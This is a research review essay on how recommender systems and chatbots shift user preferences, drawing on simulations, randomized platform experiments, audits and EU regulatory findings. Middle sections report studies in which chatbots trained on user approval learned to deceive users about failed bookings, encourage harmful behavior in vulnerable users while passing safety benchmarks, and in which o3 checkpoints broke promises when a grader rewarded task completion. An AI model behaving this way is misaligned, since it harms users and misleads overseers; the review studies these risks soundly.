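To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers start from a user's real history and let the new recommender offer a set of items. The network predicts the user's preferences and simulates a choice. The researchers add that choice to the history as if it had happened, then repeat the process from the updated history. Many such runs give a range of paths the user's preferences might take.

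They then compare these paths with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust:

distance = Σ over time of E[*x · u* − *x · u*(safe)]

Here *x* is the item the user picks under the new recommender, *u* is the user's preferences at that point, and *u*(safe) is what those preferences would have been on the trusted path. Suppose a recommender has drawn someone from gardening videos into gambling ones. A gambling video might score 0.9 under *u* and 0.1 under *u*(safe), so that step adds 0.8 to the distance.

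In one trusted path, the user's initial preferences stay fixed. The other is the natural preference shift, which the researchers approximate with a recommender that picks items at random. The overall score adds up how much the user would engage with the chosen items under their current, initial and natural preferences.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes started close together. In two regions of the range of possible tastes, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users into one small region, and a myopic one did the same more weakly. The published scores, which differ slightly from exact sums because of rounding, were:

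| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement-learning policy thus scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. The 35% gap is more informative than the 40% gap, because the researchers trained the penalized recommender on the same three quantities that make up the score but trained neither of the other two on the safe-shift terms. Of those two, the reinforcement-learning recommender got more engagement but did worse on both safe-shift terms. The penalty also cut engagement by about 30% compared with unpenalized reinforcement learning.

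These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which no real operator would have. When the researchers instead used the preferences their network had inferred, the penalized policy still scored higher, but its score fell from 16.05 to 14.87, while the unpenalized policy's rose from 6.33 to 8.91. At least in this simulation, an operator who used the method as a check before release would underestimate the problem with the unpenalized recommender, the one that most needed attention.

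A random feed is a questionable baseline because it changes people too. In the simulation, its users drifted toward the region opposite the one that reinforcement learning favored. The researchers wanted to know how people's preferences would change if they could see and digest everything on offer. They used random selection as a substitute because it at least removes the algorithm's influence over what people see.

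The content available also affects the result. The simulated users adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered, so a random feed shifts them toward whatever is most plentiful. If 60% of a site's videos were celebrity gossip, the "natural" viewer would come to like gossip, and a recommender that sustained someone's interest in chemistry would score worse on this measure. Real viewers shown random videos might also search for something better or leave, but the simulation doesn't include either option. Comparing against a random feed is therefore more defensible as a way to flag recommenders for closer inspection than as a definition of harm. The researchers use it roughly this way, and accept that it will penalize some harmless changes.

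### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four tasks:

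| Task | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant short-term experience after the user chose the act | Leave out the risks, so that more users chose it |
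| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The advice task fits the definition of steering, because the chatbot changes what undecided users do and the change raises its later ratings. But Williams and colleagues concede that this task is unrealistic. In therapy talk and political questions, the chatbot mostly tells users what they already want to hear, which is not steering.

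The booking task comes closest to a stability objective. Users give bad feedback when a booking fails, but a user who no longer wants to travel has no reason to complain. The chatbot learned to ask, for example, whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Conversations in these tasks lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and the chatbots were not noticeably more harmful. Training over a short horizon did not prevent harmful behavior in these tasks, just as it does not prevent clickbait.

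Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging self-destructive behavior, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a population in which only 2% of users would. Each conversation began with background text about the user. The text implied that the vulnerable 2% were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and give the others appropriate advice, even when the text distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two with vulnerable users.

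The safeguards they tried worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy talk, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety benchmarks, which could give its developers false confidence. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, for example with discouraging remarks about the weather. Such remarks are much harder to recognize as a problem than a false booking, which a user would eventually discover.

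Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training, and no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning, because it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good.

A later experiment removed the clues that made targeting possible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an empathetic chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

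Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training raised this rate by 3–4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, and left it unchanged when there were none. The chatbot still distinguished people at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rate rose by 11 points for people at fault who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

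When training conversations stated what each user wanted, the chatbot targeted users much as it had in the earlier study. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. A model may thus concentrate the harm on susceptible users if it can identify them, and spread a milder version across all users if it can't. Different tests are suited to detecting each pattern. Standard benchmarks for flattery and empathy mostly missed the milder, widespread pattern too.

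Some evidence suggests that simulated approval can predict the approval of real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. They measured five kinds of harmful content in each model's output, and it increased in nine of the ten cases. Some percentage increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation rose by 189% in one model's posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and fell in the other model's posts.

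El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to human participants, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated buyers had preferred the trained model about 55.9% of the time, close to the human result. Deception can explain little of this gain, because the share of the model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### Following the grader

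A chatbot that flatters users may have learned a few phrases that work, or it may have learned to follow whatever its scoring process rewards. The difference matters because the second kind of model could change its behavior whenever it learned something new about the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

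They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader that scores the model's code prefers style A and users prefer style B. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Their measure is

gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

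A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it follows the users' preference. If 70% of one copy's code used style A and 30% of the other copy's code did, the gap would be 40 percentage points. The grader and users need opposing preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

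Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and the company's leadership. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The difference was larger when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When those preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

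The trend was strong in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The method also had trouble with one of its validation cases, a model trained to please users, whose behavior slightly favored the grader in three of the four tests. The versions of o3 without safety training were not the product OpenAI released.

The tests by Højmark and colleagues provide evidence that further training can make a model's honesty depend more on what it has learned about its score. Nobody is steered in these tests, since the grader is software and the users exist only in documents. By analogy, such a model might treat users differently if it learned that its operator rewarded a low number of complaints, but the tests covered coding style and honesty, not complaints.

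### The limits of simulated users

Simulated users respond as their designers specify. In Krueger and colleagues' feed, showing users a topic always makes them like it more. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users hold their own views more strongly after seeing opposing ones, and some of Williams and colleagues' users reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. The size of the effects in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about real feeds or chatbots.

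The designers did not program in the strategies, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarize people before serving them agreeable posts, and the booking chatbot learned to mention the weather. The experiments are good evidence that common training methods can find a way to increase reward by changing users if one exists. How real people react determines whether one exists and whether it is easier to find than honest improvements.

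Williams and colleagues argue that their simulation doesn't have to be realistic for most people, because the chatbot learned to exploit susceptible users even when they were a small minority. This reasonably answers the objection that most people wouldn't reward such advice. But language models played the susceptible users consistently, whereas real people might hesitate, ignore the rating buttons or change their minds the next day. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real users, partly because the chatbots could harm them. They point instead to a separate experiment with human evaluators, in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

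Designers can also learn users' reactions from data instead of writing them by hand. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from the logs of a Chinese-language platform with 2.5 million users and 636 million recorded interactions. Given a user's history and a new item, it predicts whether the user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the item. This removes much of the guesswork about immediate reactions. A more accurate simulator can help an auditor forecast a feed's effects, but an operator could also use it to train a recommender that is better at changing people.

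Logs record how users reacted to the items that past recommenders chose, and those recommenders may already have shaped users' tastes. Logs can't show what the same people would have wanted after six months with a different feed. To find out, researchers have to give comparable groups of real users different feeds and follow the groups over time.

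## Randomised experiments on live feeds and search

When a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of its service, the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in the version they get. An election or a school holiday affects both groups alike, so if their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the version caused it. A randomized experiment can therefore show how real people react, whereas researchers running a simulation have to assume those reactions.

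Most such tests are short, however, and people's reactions change over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two common patterns. People may use a feature heavily because it is new and then lose interest, or they may use it more as time goes on. A one-week test overestimates the lasting effect in the first case and underestimates it in the second. It also misses tastes and habits that take months to form. To measure slow effects, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, spent 21 months keeping almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in nine groups that heard different amounts of advertising.

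### Rearranging search results

Researchers outside a platform can also run experiments by changing the page after it reaches the user's browser. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this to measure the performative power of search engines, meaning how far they can steer people by changing their algorithms. They recruited 85 people personally and collected about 57,000 clicks over five months, nearly all of them on Google. For each search, a browser extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or do both. Feedback from a trial round gave no sign that users noticed.

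Swapping the first two results cut the click rate of Google's top result from 43% to 24%. Moving the top result to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points. Because the researchers tested only mild changes, these figures are lower bounds on Google's power. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, the combination of ads, boxes and a one-place demotion reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for similar conduct, after finding that Google had demoted rival price-comparison services and displayed its own prominently.

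Eighty-five acquaintances and volunteers are not a representative sample, but the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the UK.

None of this shows that the participants changed. Someone who clicks on the new top result may want exactly what they wanted before and take what is nearest. The design even relies on people staying the same, because participants got a new random arrangement with each search and the analysis assumes that one search doesn't affect the next. It measures a ranking's influence while it is on the screen, and would not detect a habit that formed over months.

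The experiment provides a real example of a prediction that confirms itself. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so an engineer who looked only at clicks would have found support for every ranking tested. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though. Its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

### What users learn over months

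To find lasting changes in people, researchers have to separate what users have learned from their immediate response to what is on the screen. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they did this in Google's search advertising group. Suppose group A sees the usual number of ads for three months and group B sees more. Then

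difference in clicks = immediate effect of the extra ads + learned change in behavior

The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the service. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they added a "post-period" after the three months, in which both groups get the same service. The immediate effect is then zero, so any remaining difference comes from what users learned earlier. If group A then clicked on ads in 3.0% of searches and group B in 2.7%, the months of extra ads would have made group B 10% less inclined to click. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups behaved alike to begin with.

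This method gives results only at the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another comparison. Each day, a fresh random sample of ordinary users gets group B's version for that day only. These users have almost no history with it, so comparing them with group B shows how much group B has learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

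*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users learned to click on ads less after seeing irrelevant ads or ads that led to poor pages (ads blindness), and to click more after seeing good ones (ads sightedness). Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to quality and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although a short test might have favored showing more ads.

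These experiments are direct evidence that people changed, because the groups behaved differently while getting the same service. Google tracked browser cookies, which don't correspond exactly to people, and measured averages over whole groups. Ads sightedness is also literally steering, since the system made people more willing to click and Google benefits from clicks. Few would object, because the change came from showing people better ads. But once Google could predict such changes, it built them into the objective that its ads system optimizes. A company could do the same with a change that was profitable but bad for its users.

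The same design should work for studying complaints, although these experiments didn't test that. Suppose one of two groups had a report button that did nothing for three months, and then both groups got one that worked. If the first group still reported less, it would have learned not to complain.

### A campaign that retrained the recommender

In the post-period, both groups are back under the same ranking rules. The results are harder to interpret on a personalized feed because the recommender also learns during the test, so it has different data about the two groups and may still show them different things.

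Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case in which this probably happened. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform gave these videos a boost for a random 10% of its users:

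score = usual score + *b*

The platform didn't disclose the size of the boost, *b*. It added *b* only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed, so the boost placed at most one video in a feed that typically contains about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues analyzed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the boosted group and 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the four-fifths of the boosted group who never got a reminder.

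For people who got a reminder because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate increases of 13.5% in total use and 93% in late-night use. The 93% is probably too high for them, because it compares their extra minutes with the average user's late-night use. Anyone the boost reached was on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and so probably used it more at night than average.

The difference outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, as expected if the boost caused the difference. The campaign also didn't change the time people spent on live streams, which the feed's ranking system doesn't control.

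Luo and colleagues propose that the reminder to sleep kept people awake because the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. When the campaign forced it to show them one, they watched, and the recommender adjusted their feeds to match.

The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's updates, so they looked for traces of them in the feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, game videos took up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. The share was 2.4% smaller for books and 1.8% smaller for cars. These shifts are small, with games going from about 3.9% of the feed to about 4.1%. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans were already being recommended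 before the campaign.

The reminders might instead have advertised celebrity culture, making people more likely to watch celebrity videos and similar material when the feed offered it. Users did watch a larger share of the videos they were offered, but the share rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

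Their other evidence is weaker. They expected the largest effect among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. The estimates match this prediction, but the differences between these users and those who had seen the most are not statistically significant. Oddly, celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games.

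A change in the users could explain some of the same results. After a week of later nights, people may have got into the habit of staying up, and they may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at 8 p.m. The recommender would then have responded to their new behavior. Luo and colleagues answer that people acting out of habit should repeat their earlier viewing and not change its mix, but that holds only if people watch the same things at all hours.

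The experiment is strong evidence that a brief change to a feed can alter behavior for weeks and raise the platform's main measure of success, even when the stated aim was the opposite. It is less clear whether the change altered what people want. If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the users already wanted these videos and the platform only then learned this. The researchers did not measure how users slept or whether they were glad to have watched more.

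### Feeds and political attitudes

Clicks and viewing hours can't show whether people have come to think differently, so some researchers have added surveys. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. They describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, a browser extension either moved these posts down the feed or added more of them. Each version had its own control group.

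Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be as small as 0.2 degrees. The final survey took place a day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the shift lasted. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the calmer feed, and more while using the hostile one, but these differences had faded by the final survey.

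The changes to the feed had no detectable effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The experiment shows that a feed can change attitudes, but provides no evidence that X would profit from the change. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Time spent did fall in the longer toxicity experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which hid posts instead of moving them down.

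About three-quarters of participants said the extension made no difference to their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that "basically you can't notice anything" about the reranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X itself used. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study what happens when people switch the algorithm on as well as when they switch it off. The table gives the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed:

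| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holds anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

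Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. To measure the effect of this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end, including those of people who had been using the algorithm. This works much like a post-period, because the chronological feed applies the same rule to everyone, so a difference between groups comes mainly from the accounts they follow. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed off it. Only 599 participants, from both starting feeds, supplied this data, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

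That lasting effect could explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, those users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. Like the X users who switched the algorithm off, they had already been using an algorithmic feed. If an algorithm influences people partly by leading them to follow certain accounts, that influence may persist after it is switched off, because they still follow those accounts. Finding no change after switching off an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it never influenced anyone.

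The X experiment is not evidence that Facebook's algorithm did influence people, however. The platforms had different owners and showed different material. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed were also older and more educated on average than other users, and used X more often. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose their own feed settings may react differently for reasons the survey didn't capture, such as a stronger wish for control. Neither the X nor the Meta experiments found an effect on party loyalty or polarization. Piccardi and colleagues did shift polarization, but by targeting hostile posts directly.

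Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed some people's opinions and increased how much they used X, but didn't show that one effect caused the other. The algorithm also favored popular posts, which averaged about 13,000 likes, compared with 2,800 for posts in the chronological feed, and people may have stayed longer to see them.

### Better predictions or more predictable users?

Netflix regularly withholds improvements to its recommender from a small share of subscribers to measure their effect. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, analyzed one such test in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). The test covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other group got each update as engineers released it, including new model designs and changes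 to how heavily training weighted plays and ratings.

One might expect better targeting to funnel everyone toward the same hits. To test this, Aridor and colleagues used a standard measure of concentration:

HHI = Σ (share of title *j*)²

The index is 0.5 if two titles split all viewing equally (0.5² + 0.5²) and 0.1 if ten titles do. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones, while the less popular half of the catalog barely gained. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each subscriber played rose by 1.2%.

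Subscribers also finished more titles and gave more of them a thumbs-up, which suggests that the updates served them better. But they did not like the average title they played any more than before, perhaps because they cared less about the extra titles.

Viewing can become more varied across a population without individuals becoming harder to predict. If ten people each watch only one genre, and no two watch the same one, their combined viewing looks diverse, but a recommender could still guess each person's next choice.

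The Netflix results include the mean reciprocal rank, which is close to a measure of predictability. A play from the top row of the homepage scores 1, from the second row 1/2, and from the fourth row 1/4. The average rose by 0.1%, so the updated recommender placed the titles people played slightly nearer the top. Because the updates were routine technical improvements, the most likely reason is that the recommender predicted subscribers' choices better, but the score would also have risen if subscribers' tastes had narrowed or they had become more willing to take whatever came first. The sleep campaign's result is ambiguous in a similar way, since its users watched more of what the feed offered them.

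None of these experiments shows that users became easier to predict. To find out, researchers would need to give both groups the same recommendations after the test and use one fixed model, trained before the test began, to predict what each person does next. If the model predicted one group more accurately, the difference would have to come from the users, since both groups would have the same model and recommendations. Google's ad experiments included a suitable period after the test, but the researchers used it to measure how often people clicked, not how accurately a model could predict their clicks.

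## Audits, investigations and incidents on deployed feeds and chatbots

Researchers outside a company usually can't assign its users to different versions of a feed, so most study the version everyone gets. Some run fake accounts and record what the feed shows. Others collect real people's viewing histories. Regulators can demand internal documents, and companies sometimes explain publicly what went wrong with a product. This evidence comes from systems in ordinary use, but it usually lacks the comparison group that lets an experiment establish a cause.

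### Test accounts

A test account, or sock puppet, is a profile that a program runs from a researcher's script. If two accounts differ only in what they watch and their feeds diverge by more than chance would explain, the viewing caused the difference. Test accounts also let researchers study what a feed shows children without exposing any children to it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), for example, simulated a 16-year-old interested in beauty.

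*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Each test account watches 25 videos on a chosen topic in one day, then waits a day for the recommender to adjust. For the next 15 days, it spends an hour a day on the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. A program predicts whether each video would interest the imagined user, and the account skips any that would not after a second or two. The researchers record how the recommendations change.

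In 2023, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues published a much larger audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They gave 100,000 accounts viewing histories with different political leanings, then followed YouTube's recommendations from video to video. Partisan accounts got videos that matched their politics, along with some moderate and opposing ones. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That share never rose above 2.5%, but about 36% of accounts came across at least one such video.

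Both figures can be true because small chances add up. If each recommendation independently had a 1% chance of being problematic, an account that saw 45 of them would have this chance of meeting at least one:

1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found that their results often held only for a short time, because the platform and its videos kept changing.

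Test accounts are also of limited use for studying steering because they have no preferences to change. A script sets their reactions before the audit begins. An audit can therefore show that a feed narrows in response to certain behavior, but not that a narrower feed changes what a person wants. If an account watches every video on its topic, its feed may also narrow more than a real person's would, since a real person might get bored.

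### Bots that copy real viewers

To find out how much of people's viewing comes from the recommender, researchers need to know what the same people would have watched if they had left every choice to it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) estimates this with bots. Four bots first watch the same part of a real user's history, so that the recommender has identical information about each. One bot then continues through that user's history. The other three, the counterfactual bots, follow simple rules instead. One picks the top sidebar suggestion, another a random sidebar suggestion, and the third a random video from the homepage.

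If 40% of the videos in the real person's later history are highly partisan, but only 25% of those that the rule-following bots watch, the person's own choices account for the extra 15 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but in the study, bots that relied on the recommender alone did watch less partisan content than real people on average. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. The researchers concluded that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

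This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling typical viewers toward partisan extremes at the time. It is also consistent with the earlier audit, since a recommender can suggest a few problematic videos to many people while the heaviest viewers of those videos seek out more.

But the method takes each person's starting preferences as given. Real viewers had already used YouTube, some of them for years, and its recommendations may have helped form those preferences. If a recommender had built up a viewer's taste for partisan videos over years and then offered slightly milder ones, the bot results would make it look like a moderating influence.

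### Donated histories

Users can also download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. For *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, 100 TikTok users shared their records for $15 each. Their histories contained a median of 46,600 different videos, and they saw 332 a day on average. But donors are volunteers, and 96 of these 100 were under 35. The records can also have gaps. According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), TikTok's viewing history gives a link to each video and the time the user started it, so researchers have to infer how long the person watched.

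*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2024) analyzed 9.2 million recommendations received by 347 TikTok users who donated their data. The users' daily use increased with their time on the platform, while their attention to the videos, as the researchers measured it, stayed at about 45%.

Use may have risen because the feed made people want more of it, because the recommender got better at finding videos they already liked, or because they formed a habit. Also, people whose interest faded would mostly have quit before anyone asked them for their data, so the sample would mostly contain people whose use held steady or grew.

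A related study from the same year, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* by Vombatkere and colleagues, attributed 30–50% of the first thousand videos users saw to interests they had already shown. At least half of the videos were therefore not attributed to those interests, although an average can hide a few people whose feeds narrowed severely.

Evidence of steering has to link a change in a person to an earlier change in that person's feed, and neither result does. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) noted that existing TikTok research had not linked how users developed over time to the recommendations they received.

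### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can require platforms to hand over internal data. It enforces the Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms must assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them. In 2026 it announced three sets of preliminary findings about how feeds hold people's attention.

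In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on February 6, the European Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized recommender could harm users. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false" and said the company would challenge them by every available means.

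*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, July 10, 2026) makes similar charges against Meta. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective screen-time breaks and a recommender less oriented toward engagement. Meta replied that the findings ignored its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day (ABC News, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, 2026). The Commission had already considered Meta's time limits, including those on by default for teenagers, and judged that they did not meaningfully reduce use.

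For both cases the Commission lists the same kinds of evidence: the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, their answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts. Its announcements include no figures for how much any feature increased use. In both, the Commission asserts that endless new content shifts people's brains into "autopilot mode". In the TikTok announcement it adds that, according to scientific research, this may lead to compulsive behavior and weaken self-control. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the evidence from inside the companies supports the findings.

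The third case is closest to steering because it concerns the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explained on November 6 that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, that they had obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, without needing the algorithm itself. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because their concern was the repetition.

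Commission officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. This is understandable, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the tests. Academic auditors sometimes withhold material too. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, did not release its automation scripts, to prevent misuse.

The Commission found that refreshing TikTok's feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the official explanation that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over users' choice to see less of something. If so, a person who lingers on an upsetting video and then asks for fewer like it may get more. TikTok users had complained about the "not interested" button for years. *When 'For You'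 Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of these controls, adds that even when they have a measurable effect, it may be smaller than users expect.

If users give up on the button, a company that tracks presses might conclude that its recommendations have improved. This is an inference from the Commission's description, and nobody has reported testing it.

TikTok's own measurements have a similar weakness. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report, in which TikTok rates the remaining risk from this and related problems as medium. The rating draws on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's system for spreading out similar videos handles material that doesn't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether users still get repeated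 videos on the same theme. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

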